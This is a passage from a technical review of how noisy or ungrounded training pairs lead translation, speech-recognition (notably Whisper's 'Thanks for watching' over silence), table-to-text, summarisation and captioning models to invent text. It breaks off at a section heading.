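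They found a larger effect with back-translation, in which a model translates text from the target language back into the source language to create extra pairs. They translated a million English sentences into German by sampling from each noisy model. The rule flagged 7,280 outputs from the model trained on repeated targets and 5,009 from the one trained on varied noise, but only 3 and 12 from the two models trained on repeated sources. They don't report a figure for a clean model in this test.

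Of the million outputs from the model trained on repeated targets, 176,184 were translations it had also given for other sentences. For the models trained on repeated sources, the number was below 70, so different sentences rarely share a translation for legitimate reasons. This count is far stronger evidence than the hand check, which found only two hallucinations in the same direction of translation. Raunak and colleagues did not train new models on the generated data, so they did not measure how much of the problem would carry over to a second model.

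### Which kinds of noise do the damage

Real web data contain many kinds of noise at once. Khayrallah and Koehn checked 200 German–English pairs from an early, unfiltered version of ParaCrawl and judged only 23% acceptable. In 41%, the two sentences were not translations of each other. Another 20% had the same language on both sides, and in 4% the target was an untranslated copy of the source.

Adding as much raw web data as there was clean data lowered the neural translation system's BLEU score from 27.2 to 17.3. An older statistical system, which assembles translations from phrase pairs counted in the data, improved slightly, from 24.0 to 25.2. The raw data clearly contained some useful pairs, but the neural system was much more sensitive to the flaws in the rest.

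When Khayrallah and Koehn tested one kind of noise at a time, untranslated copies did far more harm than shuffled pairs. Adding copies equal to 5% of the clean data lowered the score by 9.6 points, close to the 9.9 points lost with the raw web data, where 4% of the pairs were such copies. So the copies may well have caused most of the loss from the web data, even though unrelated sentences were ten times as common. Khayrallah and Koehn do not draw this conclusion themselves.

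It also mattered which side of the pair was wrong. Pairs with English on both sides lowered the score by at most half a point, presumably because the system only had to translate German and these pairs had taught it nothing about German input. Even when half of all the training sentences were paired with French targets, only 6.7% of the output was in French. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute this to subject matter, because the test sentences were more like the clean data than like the source sentences in the French pairs. This is again what we would expect if the model learned a separate mismatch rate for each kind of input.

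Partly wrong targets seem to do less harm than unrelated ones. In *Beyond Noise*, Briakou and Carpuat (2021) started with about 750,000 French–English pairs that a classifier had judged equivalent. They corrupted a growing share of these pairs by replacing words with more general or more specific ones, swapping phrases, or deleting part of a sentence. Corrupting 20% of the pairs lowered the BLEU score by at most 0.4 points, while corrupting 50% lowered it by 0.5 to 5.9 points, depending on the type of corruption.

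The models' predictions also became less certain, and the models got stuck in loops more often, almost twice as often when 55% of the training data contained naturally occurring partial mismatches. But BLEU is a poor measure of invented details, because a translation with one wrong name or number overlaps almost completely with the correct one. Many invented details could therefore lower the score only slightly.

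### Taking mismatches out

The best-known removal experiment used short restaurant descriptions written by crowd workers. Each input was a list of facts, such as the restaurant's name, type of food, price range and area. The dataset's creators estimated that about 40% of the descriptions left something out or added something. For example, a coffee shop called Cotto was by the riverside in one list but in the city centre in one of that list's descriptions.

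In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) left the descriptions unchanged and used a script to find the facts each one mentioned and rewrite its list to match. They then trained the same models on the original and the corrected data, and counted how many facts the models left out, added or got wrong.

| Share of facts in the output that were | Original data | Corrected data |
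|---|---|---|
| Missing | 15.77% | 0.56% |
| Added | 0.06% | 0.20% |
| Given a wrong value | 0.11% | 0.21% |
| Total errors | 15.94% | 0.97% |

The table shows results for a basic model on the original test set. Correcting the training pairs also lowered the error rate from 4.27% to 0.12% for a version that generated several descriptions and chose the one that best matched the input. In both cases, the correction removed well over 90% of the errors. It also helped the basic model more than adding the selection step did.

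But nearly all of these errors were omissions. The basic model added almost nothing even before the correction, so the experiment is good evidence that mismatched pairs teach a model to leave facts out, but weak evidence that they teach it to invent them. This is possibly because there is only one way to omit a fact and many ways to make one up, so the omissions in the training data reinforced each other while the additions did not. When Dušek and colleagues corrected only for facts missing from the descriptions, the basic model's error rate fell to 2.61%, compared with 13.09% when they corrected only for additions.

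Correcting the data also made the inputs more varied. Dušek and colleagues think accuracy rather than variety explains most of the improvement, since models trained on corrected data also did better on a corrected and equally varied test set. However, they did not completely separate the two effects. A second type of model improved only slightly, with its error rate falling from 31.51% to 29.37%, so clean pairs do little for a model that handles the task badly for other reasons.

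### A commercial speech recogniser

Petrocheilos, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026) give a rare account from a working product in *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer*. They work for the company that sells the recogniser and released neither the models nor the training data, so outsiders cannot check most of what they report.

An early version was trained on a collection with about 40,000 recordings whose transcripts did not match closely enough. It invented fluent, plausible continuations instead of transcribing the audio. The team then filtered out transcripts that had an implausible number of words per minute or that software could not align with the audio. They report a hallucination rate of zero in every test since. That cannot be true of all their models, because in their own results a retrained version of Whisper wrote text for every clip without speech. They also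 do not report training a model on the same collection without the 40,000 recordings, so other changes may have contributed to the improvement.

The team investigated a later fault more carefully, writing down a plan for finding the cause before running any tests. A model had begun to write stock phrases whatever the audio contained. The team retrained it with different parts of the training data left out and counted the stock phrases on a fixed test, where a model without the fault produced 17 or 18. Leaving out artificially noisy recordings gave 24 phrases, and leaving out a package of short utterances and silent clips with empty targets gave 20. From this difference of four phrases between single training runs, the team concluded that the package had caused the fault.

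After the team dropped the package and added Greek recordings with pseudo-labels (transcripts written by another model), the stock phrases became more frequent. The team now blamed the combination of standardising the text of these transcripts and using the recordings more often than the rest of the data. Repetition would fit the other experiments, but the team gives no counts for this second diagnosis. An audit also found that the original model already produced some stock phrases before the team trained it. The team eventually deleted a list of phrases from the output, which reduced the count from 26 to 0 but did not show where the phrases had come from.

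### What the experiments leave untested

The main gap is that Raunak and colleagues started with 160,000 pairs, a tiny fraction of the number in the web collections that large models learn from. They expect their findings to carry over because web data contain the same kinds of noise and large translation systems also hallucinate. That is plausible, but hallucinations in large systems could have other causes.

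In a larger experiment, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (*Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, 2022) trained translation models on up to 512 million pairs. In some of the training sets, they shuffled 10% of the pairs and also deleted words and altered characters at random. More data kept lowering the loss, but their fitted curves level off at about 2.0 with noise in the targets, compared with about 0.9 with clean data, as one would expect when the share of noise stays the same. They measured loss rather than counting ungrounded outputs, and they did not isolate the effect of the shuffled pairs.

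Models that have already learned a language from large amounts of text may be less affected by mismatched pairs. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three language models to translate from English to French after replacing up to 40% of the targets with unrelated sentences. At 40%, Llama 2 7B lost only 1.6 BLEU points from a score of 52.0, while the much smaller and older GPT-2 fell from 5.1 to 1.8. Size is not the only possible explanation, because the study updated all of GPT-2's parameters but only small added components in the larger models. The replacements were also random sentences, whereas the experiments in translation and speech both suggest that repeated targets do more harm.

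Artificial noise is also simpler than real noise. *How to Learn in a Noisy World?* (2024) points out that misaligned sentences on the web often share part of their meaning, unlike sentences paired at random. These partial matches may make it harder for a model to learn which inputs have unreliable targets.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, reviewed the translation experiments and concluded that there was still no systematic understanding of when hallucinations arise. None of these experiments was the most direct test for subtitle credits, which would be to train a large speech recogniser twice on the same web video, once with the credits and once without, and count how often each version writes text over silence.

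## Why do speech recognisers write "Thanks for watching" over silence?

OpenAI released the trained Whisper models but kept the dataset private, according to a reply in Hugging Face's *Māori language governance & removal*. Only OpenAI could therefore train Whisper with and without subtitle credits to compare the results. The case that credits cause the invented text depends instead on OpenAI's description of the data, the code it published and the text the models write.

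### How OpenAI built the training data

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI prepared the 680,000 hours of audio it collected from the internet with existing transcripts. About 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, another 125,000 paired non-English speech with an English translation, and the rest was in English.

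The team first found many poor transcripts, so it wrote automatic filters. Several looked for transcripts produced by other speech recognisers, which Whisper would otherwise have learned to imitate. A transcript entirely in capitals, for example, probably came from a machine. Another filter dropped pairs whose speech and transcript were in different languages, unless the transcript was in English and could serve as a translation. The team also removed near-duplicate transcripts.

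They then cut the recordings into 30-second segments and paired each segment with the part of the transcript that fell within it. They included only a sample of the segments without speech. After training a first model, they ranked the data sources by error rate and size, and inspected them by hand to find and remove the worst. Even after the filters, they found many transcripts that covered only part of the speech or were misaligned with it, as well as machine-generated captions. They do not say how much they removed.

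A subtitle credit would probably pass all these checks. A person wrote it, in the right language and with ordinary punctuation. Two film transcripts that share only a credit are not near-duplicates, and one line at the end of a film hardly affects the error rate of its source. Cutting the audio into segments may make credits more harmful, because a credit that is one line among hundreds in a film's full transcript can be the entire target for a segment of closing music. Radford and colleagues do not mention credits, so this is an inference from the filters they describe.

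### The guessed speaker names

Whisper's developers fixed a similar problem. During development, the models tended to add speakers' names to their transcripts, and the names were plausible but almost always wrong. Many of the training transcripts named the speaker, but 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who is talking, so the audio only partly supported these transcripts. The developers trained the models briefly on transcripts without speaker names, which stopped them from adding names.

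This fix is the closest thing to a removal experiment on a model of Whisper's size. Radford and colleagues give no counts and no comparison with a model that received the same amount of extra training on ordinary transcripts. But ordinary transcripts included the names, so more of them probably would not have ended the behaviour. The fix also required finding the transcripts that contained names. Credits and sign-offs are probably harder to find, because their wording varies and Whisper covers almost a hundred languages.

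### What happens to a silent segment

Whisper has a special token for segments without speech, but the released code prevents the model from ever outputting it.

In training, every target begins with control tokens: a start token, then one for the language and one for the task, either transcription or translation. The words come next, sometimes with time markers, and then a token that ends the text. If a segment has no speech, the no-speech token replaces the language token.

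Radford and colleagues do not explain how they decided which segments had no speech. In the code that OpenAI (2022) first released, the token for these segments is named "no captions", which suggests that the team labelled a segment as having no speech when the transcript had no text for it. If so, closing music with a subtitle credit counted as speech, and the model was trained to output a language token, the transcription token and the credit for it.

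When someone uses the model, the code first detects the language, unless the user has chosen one. It considers only the language tokens, so it picks a language even if the no-speech token is the most likely. It then inserts the start, language and task tokens, and the model continues from there. The code records the probability of the no-speech token at the start position but prevents the model from outputting it. By default, it also prevents the model from ending the text immediately, so the model has to write something unless time markers are on, in which case it can write one marker and stop.

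Inserting a language token probably puts the model in a context where, in training, silence almost always came with text. Silent segments without text had a no-speech token instead of a language token. The silent segments that did have a language token were mostly those with a credit, or with a line of dialogue that belonged to a neighbouring segment. The mismatch rate for silence after a language token would then be close to 100%.

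This conclusion is an inference from the training format and the code, and no source states it. It has at least one exception, because the target can be a time marker without any words if the only caption in a segment begins near the end and runs into the next segment. The inference fits one later result, in which Zolkepli greatly reduced the invented text by retraining Whisper on silent clips with an empty target after the language token. But training on silence might have helped even if the explanation were wrong.

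The recorded probability of the no-speech token is useful only after the model has written its text. Radford and colleagues found it too unreliable on its own, so they added a second test. Whisper treats a segment as silent only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the written tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% per token. OpenAI's *Bugfix*, a note on a later correction to the code, confirms that both conditions should be required.

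This safeguard is weakest against stock phrases. Once one has begun, its remaining words are nearly certain, which raises the average log-probability. The credit in the earlier silent-clip example averaged −0.86 per token, so Whisper would keep it even if the no-speech probability were 99%.

Lowering the no-speech threshold does little. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 reduced the average share of non-speech clips for which Whisper large-v3 produced text from 47.2% to 46.0%. Changing the model's internal activity worked better. The study compared this activity between non-speech clips that led to invented text and those that did not, found the main directions in which it differed, and removed them whenever the no-speech probability was above 0.05. On one test set, the share of clips with text fell from 44.3%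 to 8.4%, but Whisper also rejected 2.9% of clear speech recordings as silence, up from 0.04%.

*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the coming error even earlier, in the part of the network that processes the audio. Adjusting the activity there lowered the hallucination rate for large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3%. So the model already contains the information needed to reject many of these clips, but does not normally use it well.

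Short recordings may have a further disadvantage. Whisper always processes 30 seconds at a time, and its code pads anything shorter with digital silence. In training, the segments most likely to need padding were the last ones in each file, where credits and sign-offs appear. A short clip followed by silence may therefore resemble the end of a video. This is speculation, but it would help explain why clip length affects how often Whisper invents text. Barański and colleagues (2025) found this effect, and the study of internal activity interprets it as a sign that the word-by-word writing process plays a part.

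### Tracing the phrases to subtitles

The German credit that Healy quotes, "Untertitelung des ZDF für funk, 2017", names a broadcaster, an online service for young people and a year. Nobody says such a line aloud in a programme, so Whisper is very unlikely to have learned it from a correct transcript. Unlike many recent systems, Whisper had no separate training on text before it learned from the audio pairs. The original models therefore learned language only from the transcripts, and this line must have been among them in much the same form.

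The origin of "Thanks for watching" is less clear, because people do say it in videos. Whisper could have learned the phrase from correct transcripts of spoken sign-offs or from transcripts that didn't match their audio, and we can't tell which from the wording alone.

Similar phrases turn up in many languages. Zolkepli lists a Russian line meaning "to be continued" and a Malay one meaning "thanks for watching", and has merged several public collections into a list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. Most entries occurred only once, and many are fragments rather than stock phrases. But on 4,421 real recordings without speech, 53.6% of large-v3's output exactly matched an entry on the list. For recordings with speech from the same collection, the figure was around 20%.

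Some sign-offs clearly don't come from the recording. The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* describes a 2011 Amharic news broadcast from Ethiopian television that had nothing to do with web video. Whisper consistently added the kind of appeal that YouTube channels make to their viewers. This is good evidence that web video shaped Whisper's language prior, although it doesn't show whether the appeals in the training data were spoken or only written.

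Some of what Whisper writes over noise is not boilerplate. In the examples from the study of internal activity, Whisper transcribed a crowing rooster as "i'm the best" and a car horn as "the train is coming up". It transcribed a barking dog as "dog, dog, dog, dog", which describes the sound but is still wrong as a transcript of speech. That output may come from subtitles for deaf viewers. Other outputs were "so", "you" and "thank you", which are too common in ordinary speech to trace to a source.

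In the notes that came with Whisper's first release, OpenAI says that noisy training data can lead the models to write words that nobody spoke. It hypothesises that this happens because the models combine transcribing the audio with predicting the next word from their general knowledge of language. These explanations are compatible, since Whisper got its knowledge of language from those same noisy transcripts.

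According to Hugging Face, which hosts the models, OpenAI trained large-v3 on 1 million hours of audio with scraped transcripts and 4 million hours with pseudo-labels, which are transcripts generated by the earlier large-v2. In Zolkepli's tests, large-v2 produced words for 98.7% of music clips and 85.7% of silent ones, so its pseudo-labels could easily have contained invented sign-offs unless OpenAI removed them. Large-v3 did somewhat better, producing words for 97.0% of music clips and 61.9% of silent ones. The pseudo-labels may have preserved the problem, but there is no sign that they made it worse.

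### Invented sentences in real speech

Most people use Whisper on speech with pauses rather than on silence or noise. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it on interviews from AphasiaBank, an archive of recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, and sent them to OpenAI's online transcription service in April and May 2023.

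Invented text often changed from one run to the next, so the researchers looked for segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said. They then checked these by hand. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper wrote "Take the bread and add butter" in both runs, but continued with a mixing bowl and softened butter in April and with an egg wash in May.

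The researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Across both runs, these segments gave 312 transcripts with invented text, and the researchers judged 38% of them harmful. Of the 312 transcripts, 19% contained violent, sexual or stereotyping text, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health problems, and 8% imitated a video presenter, thanked an audience or gave a web address. Some transcripts fell into more than one group. After a speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller".

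Transcripts contained hallucinations in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from other speakers. The gap remained, at 1.8% against 1.1%, when the researchers compared people of similar age, sex, education and other characteristics. They suspect that pauses explain it. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia had no voice in it, compared with 15% for the other speakers. In a statistical model that also included aphasia, hallucinations were more common in segments with a higher share of time without voice. But within each group, this share was very similar in segments with and without hallucinations. Among speakers with aphasia, it averaged 42.4% in segments with hallucinations and 40.6% in the rest. Pauses probably contribute to hallucinations, but they do not predict well which segments will contain them.

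Only 8% of the affected transcripts contained phrases typical of web video, such as "Thank you for watching!" after an unfinished sentence about Cinderella. Most of the rest continued the speaker's story or repeated parts of it. Most of these errors therefore seem to come from the model's language prior rather than from credits and sign-offs in the training data.

The 8% is probably too low, because the search missed any invented text that was the same in both runs. Koenecke and colleagues were surprised that the text varied, because they had left the randomness setting at zero. A likely reason is a safeguard in Whisper, described by Radford and colleagues. Whisper first picks the most likely tokens. If their average log-probability is below −1, or the text is very repetitive, it tries again with increasing randomness. Low-probability inventions therefore vary between runs, while a high-probability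 stock phrase is accepted on the first try and comes out the same. If the online service worked this way, the search was most likely to miss stock phrases.

When the researchers ran the 187 segments through the recogniser again in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations. In the spring, 83% of the transcripts of these segments had contained invented text, so chance cannot explain the drop. The researchers attribute it to updates OpenAI made in November. In a random sample of 250 segments, they found one new hallucination.

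They also sent the 187 segments to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable invented text. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison favours the other services, because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper failed. A service that failed only on other segments would have looked faultless. Still, the recordings themselves are unlikely to have caused the problem, since none of the five companies' services did the same.

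### Why published rates differ so much

Published rates at which the same model produces text from audio without speech range from about 20% to 100%. In the largest test, Barański and colleagues ran large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech and got text for 40.3% of them. The table compares this with results from Zolkepli, who tested silent clips and took the model's first answer, and from the study of internal activity, which kept the no-speech threshold on. FSD50K, ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K are public collections of everyday sounds.

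| Audio without speech | Decoding | What counts as a hallucination | Rate for large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301,317 mixed recordings | Mostly default settings, English chosen | Text, ignoring punctuation | 40.3% |
| ESC-50 (800 clips) | No-speech threshold on | Any text | 44.3% |
| UrbanSound8K (8,732 clips) | No-speech threshold on | Any text | 76.1% |
| FSD50K (8,621 clips) | No-speech threshold on | Any text | 21.4% |
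| FSD50K (1,168 clips) | First answer, no retries | Words | 89.9% |
| FSD50K (1,168 clips) | First answer, no retries | Any text | 100% |
| Silence with faint room noise (42 clips) | First answer, no retries | Words | 61.9% |
| Silence with faint room noise (42 clips) | First answer, no retries | Any text | 100% |

The decoding safeguards seem to make the most difference. On clips from FSD50K, the rate was 21.4% with the threshold and 89.9% or 100% without retries. The two groups of clips differed, but both excluded voices, so the choice of clips probably doesn't explain most of the gap. However, the study reports the same figure as the 21.4%, to two decimal places, for the much smaller Whisper small, so one of the two may be a copying error.

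Zolkepli puts more weight on what each researcher counts as a hallucination, and suggests that this alone can change a published rate more than tenfold. The effect is smaller in Zolkepli's own results, where counting a lone full stop as a hallucination raises the rate on silence from 61.9% to 100%. Some of these full stops might come from the rule that forbids the model from ending the text immediately, which forces it to write something.

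The kind of sound also affects how often a model writes text. With the same settings, large-v3 wrote text for 44.3% of the clips in ESC-50 and 76.1% of those in UrbanSound8K, which consists of city noises such as jackhammers and idling engines. Whisper small did so for 23.5% and 12.3%. Aparin and colleagues also found a higher rate for large-v3 (86.9%) than for Whisper small (72.6%). Larger models are better at transcribing speech, but these tests give no reason to expect them to write less text when there is no speech.

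Many products may behave more like the lower rows of the table. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, lacks Whisper's thresholds for silence, low probability and repetition.

### Speech detectors and phrase lists

Users cannot easily retrain Whisper on better data, but they can filter its input or output. Barański and colleagues proposed a "bag of hallucinations", a list of common invented phrases that a program deletes from the transcript. Alternatively, a voice activity detector can remove the parts without speech before the audio reaches Whisper.

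The study of internal activity compared the phrase list with the detector on ESC-50, UrbanSound8K and FSD50K. The list lowered the average rate for large-v3 only from 47.2% to 44.1%, while the detector lowered it to 5.2%. This was not quite a fair test of the original list, because the researchers made their own from 1,200 clips, whereas Barański and colleagues selected 294 phrases from far more recordings. But any list will miss phrases that nobody has added to it, such as "the train is coming up".

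A list can also delete real speech, because people do say "thank you" and "thanks for watching". Zolkepli therefore recommends using one only on audio already known to contain no speech. The detector, by contrast, rejected none of the speech recordings in the test, and the word error rate on clear speech was lower with it than without it (2.7% against 4.1%). These recordings were audiobooks, where speech is easy to detect. Quiet or interrupted speech would be harder, and a detector cannot stop Whisper from adding a sentence to a segment that contains a voice.

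### Newer speech models

Other speech recognisers besides Whisper also write text over noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech, not OpenAI's model, tested several newer systems on recordings of noise alone. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the recordings, and Fun-ASR for 29.3%. A version of Qwen2-Audio that the researchers had trained further did so for 35.5%.

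These figures are not directly comparable with Whisper's because the recordings were different. The study describes its comparison systems as fine-tuned, so the released versions may behave differently. It reports how often the systems wrote text but not which phrases they wrote, so it provides no evidence about whether subtitle credits were the cause. The researchers' own system, which they trained to recognise uncertain audio, wrote text for 4.5% of the recordings.

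Zolkepli names two newer models that learned from Whisper's transcripts: Distil-Whisper, a smaller and faster version of Whisper, and NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2. NVIDIA's method removes known hallucinations from these transcripts before training. Zolkepli argues that such filters solve only half the problem because they remove the silent clips along with the invented text, so the new model never learns what to write when nobody is speaking. Zolkepli did not test either model on silence to confirm this. NVIDIA seems to have anticipated the problem, since it added recordings without speech to Canary's training data to reduce hallucinations.

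## What if the text is true but cannot be inferred from the input?

Whisper learned to guess speakers' names from transcripts that included names that were probably right but could seldom be inferred from the audio. Such pairs are harder to filter out than subtitle credits because the text is accurate, relevant and often well written. A dataset can contain only true text and still train a model to make up details that its input doesn't support.

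### How true targets teach a model to guess

Suppose a model writes one-sentence biographies from tables that give a name, an occupation and a date of birth. In 60% of the training pairs, the target also gives the person's birthplace, always correctly. London is the most common birthplace, at 5% of those given. Nothing in the tables shows who comes from London, so the model minimizes its loss by matching these frequencies. It assigns a 60% probability to naming a birthplace and, if it names one, a 5% probability to London.

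A system that always takes the most likely token will write "born in", because most targets include a birthplace, and then "London", because no other place is more likely. If new people resemble those in the training data, "London" is wrong for 95% of them. Sampling would vary the places but would not make more of them correct. Real tables contain clues, such as a Polish surname, which improve the guess but also make a wrong guess more believable.

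Kang and colleagues, who trained Llama 2 to answer "I don't know", give a general form of this argument. For the training examples that a model cannot work out, it can still lower its loss by learning a single distribution P over outputs:

P = the distribution that minimises the sum of loss(P, target) over those examples

They call this an intelligent "blind guess" because P is the same for every input. Under log loss, P is the frequency of each target among those examples.

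A model's blind guesses also depend on its training objective. Kang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers. Their models answered questions with four options, plus a fifth for abstaining. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the models guessed more and more at random as the questions became less familiar. When abstaining scored 0, they abstained instead. A random guess scores −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. Log loss resembles the first scheme, since a sentence without a birthplace is a wrong output whenever the target has one.

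### Biographies and the PARENT score

WikiBio pairs the infobox of a Wikipedia article, a table of facts about a person, with the article's first sentence. For *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019), Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each pair in a sample. By majority vote, 62% of the sentences contained information that a reader could not infer from the table. This figure is rough, since agreement between the workers was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.30), partly because they had different ideas of a reasonable inference.

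One infobox lists Michael Dahlquist as a drummer, born in Seattle in 1965, who died in 2005. The reference, a sentence from Wikipedia, adds that he played in the band Silkworm. That detail makes the reference a poor training target and a poor standard for judging a model. BLEU and the similar measure ROUGE give a lower score to an output that leaves Silkworm out. Dhingra and colleagues designed PARENT to compare the output with the table as well as the reference. They illustrate it with three made-up outputs, which all begin with Dahlquist's name and dates.

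| How the output ends | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| a drummer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU is highest for the false sentence, and ROUGE is lowest for the one with the most correct information. Only PARENT ranks the three sentences correctly.

PARENT works with short sequences of one to four words. For each sequence *g*, w(*g*) estimates how well the table supports it. In the simplest version, w(*g*) is the share of its words that occur in the table. Precision measures how much of the output has support:

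precision = average over every *g* in the output of [r(*g*) + (1 − r(*g*)) · w(*g*)]

Here r(*g*) is 1 if the reference contains the sequence and 0 if not, with an adjustment for repeats. A sequence in the reference therefore gets full credit, and any other sequence gets credit only to the extent that the table supports it.

Recall measures how much the output covers, and it has two parts:

recall against the reference = sum of w(*g*) over every *g* in both texts / sum of w(*g*) over every *g* in the reference

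recall against the table = average share of each table entry's words that the output contains in the same order

recall = (recall against the reference)^(1 − λ) · (recall against the table)^λ

The weight λ is larger when the reference covers little of the table. Precision and the recall against the reference are each a geometric mean over the four sequence lengths. The final score is the F-score, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), averaged over all examples.

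If we count only single words, three of the six words in "in the California band Grateful Dead" get credit, because "in", "the" and "band" are in the reference and the other three are in neither the reference nor the table. In "from Seattle, Washington", two of the three words get credit, because "Seattle" is in the reference and "Washington" is in the table. "Silkworm" isn't in the table, so it has a weight of zero in the recall, and leaving it out doesn't lower the recall.

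To test PARENT, Dhingra and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between pairs of texts for 1,100 tables. Across four types of system, the correlation with the workers' preferences was 0.91 for PARENT and 0.55 for BLEU. Across 13 settings of the best system, it was 0.76 for PARENT, 0.41 for BLEU and −0.59 for ROUGE, so tuning that system by ROUGE would have tended to favor worse settings. PARENT is much less reliable for individual sentences. It agreed with the workers on which of two texts was better about 60% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

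The workers had instructions to penalize any added information, "even if it is true/valuable". They preferred the best system's sentences to the ones from Wikipedia. The correlations therefore show that PARENT's scores correlate with the judgments of people who apply a strict standard of grounding. Other readers might have preferred a sentence that mentions Silkworm.

PARENT also fails to penalize unsupported details that are easy to guess. It gives full credit to anything in the reference, on the assumption that a model is unlikely to invent the same unsupported detail. That is reasonable for the name of a little-known band, but a model that calls everyone American would often match the reference and get credit each time. Despite this weakness, *ToTTo* (2020), a later table dataset, adapts PARENT to count only the relevant cells, and Rebuffel and colleagues used PARENT as a training reward.

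### News summaries

XSum contains 226,711 BBC articles. The "summary" of each is the journalist's introductory sentence, and the input is the rest of the article. The introduction often gives a first name, a date or a job title that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so a model trained on these pairs has to produce details that its input lacks.

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) gave trained annotators 500 of these articles, each with the journalist's sentence and summaries from four models. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators marked at least one word in common. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the hallucinated model summaries were nevertheless true.

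| Summary by | Misrepresents the article | Adds information | Either | Hallucinated but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC journalist | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |
| PtGen (recurrent network) | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.6% |
| TConvS2S (convolutional network) | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.4% |
| TranS2S (Transformer) | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 4.6% |
| BertS2S (pretrained Transformer) | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 7.8% |

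The models added information about as often as the journalists did. But the journalists presumably knew their additions were true, whereas annotators confirmed as true only 3% to 11% of the models' hallucinated summaries. For an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, one model wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had won the election. Another correctly added the year, 2016, which is not in the article, but in the same sentence invented a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin.

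The figures in the last column are probably too low, because a summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed and nothing else in it was wrong. Maynez and colleagues did not train a model on XSum pairs with fully supported summaries, so the similar rates of added information suggest a cause but do not prove it. Copying the journalists' habits cannot explain all the errors, because the models misrepresented the article more than twice as often as the journalists did.

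### Captions without names

Google removed names and places from the target captions in its image dataset Conceptual Captions before training. In *Conceptual Captions*, Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) started with more than 5 billion web images and kept the 0.2% that passed automatic filters. One filter required at least one word of the alt text to match a label that an image classifier had given the picture. This removes unrelated text, but a caption that passes because of the word "stage" can still name a singer, a venue and a date.

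To find out what such captions would teach, the team trained a model on filtered alt text with the names left in. Given a photograph of Jimmy Barnes performing at the Sydney Entertainment Centre, the model wrote "Singer Justin Bieber performs onstage during the Billboard Music Awards at the MGM". The model could tell from the picture only that a singer was on a stage, and it guessed the rest based on what such captions usually contain.

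The team's software then rewrote the captions in four steps:

1. It removed proper nouns, numbers and units that modify another noun, so that "Italian cuisine" became "cuisine".
2. It deleted dates, durations and phrases such as "in Los Angeles".
3. It looked up the remaining names in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things, and replaced each with a general term such as "actor".
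4. It merged repetitions, turning "actor and actor" into "actors".

One caption named Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart, the film they were promoting, the festival, the date and the town. It became "actors attend the premiere at festival".

The rewriting left about 20% of the captions too short or incoherent to use. The team then kept only captions in which every general term occurred more than 100 times in the collection, which were about 55% of the rest. Together, the two steps discarded more than half of the captions that had passed the filters.

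Some of the lost information was visible in the pictures. "Two sculptures" became "sculptures", and "British Airways Airbus A319 aircraft" became "aircraft", although a model could count the sculptures and might read the airline's name. The software also made mistakes. Hugging Face's copy of the dataset, *conceptual captions*, includes the caption "us state speaks during a demonstration thursday". The software had probably mistaken a speaker's name for a state, and it failed to remove the day of the week.

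Most raters judged 90.3% of a sample of 4,000 finished captions to be good. But Sharma and colleagues show only one output from the model trained with names, so they do not measure how much the rewriting reduced invention. In Google's announcement of the dataset, Sharma and Soricut (2018) justify the rewriting by arguing that a model would struggle to infer names from pixels while also learning to write.

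Three years later, some of the same researchers largely reversed the decision. In *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) collected 12.4 million pairs for pretraining, which is meant to teach a model about as many things as possible before it trains on a specific task. They replaced only people's names, using a placeholder to protect privacy. "Zanzibar" appeared 1,138 times and "mangosteen" 212 times, while neither had appeared in the earlier dataset. The share of captions that fit their image well fell to 76.6%, based on a check of 100 examples with a different rating scale. The new collection was also four times as large and more loosely filtered, so the change in how names were handled does not alone explain the larger vocabulary or the lower accuracy.

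### X-ray reports that mention earlier scans

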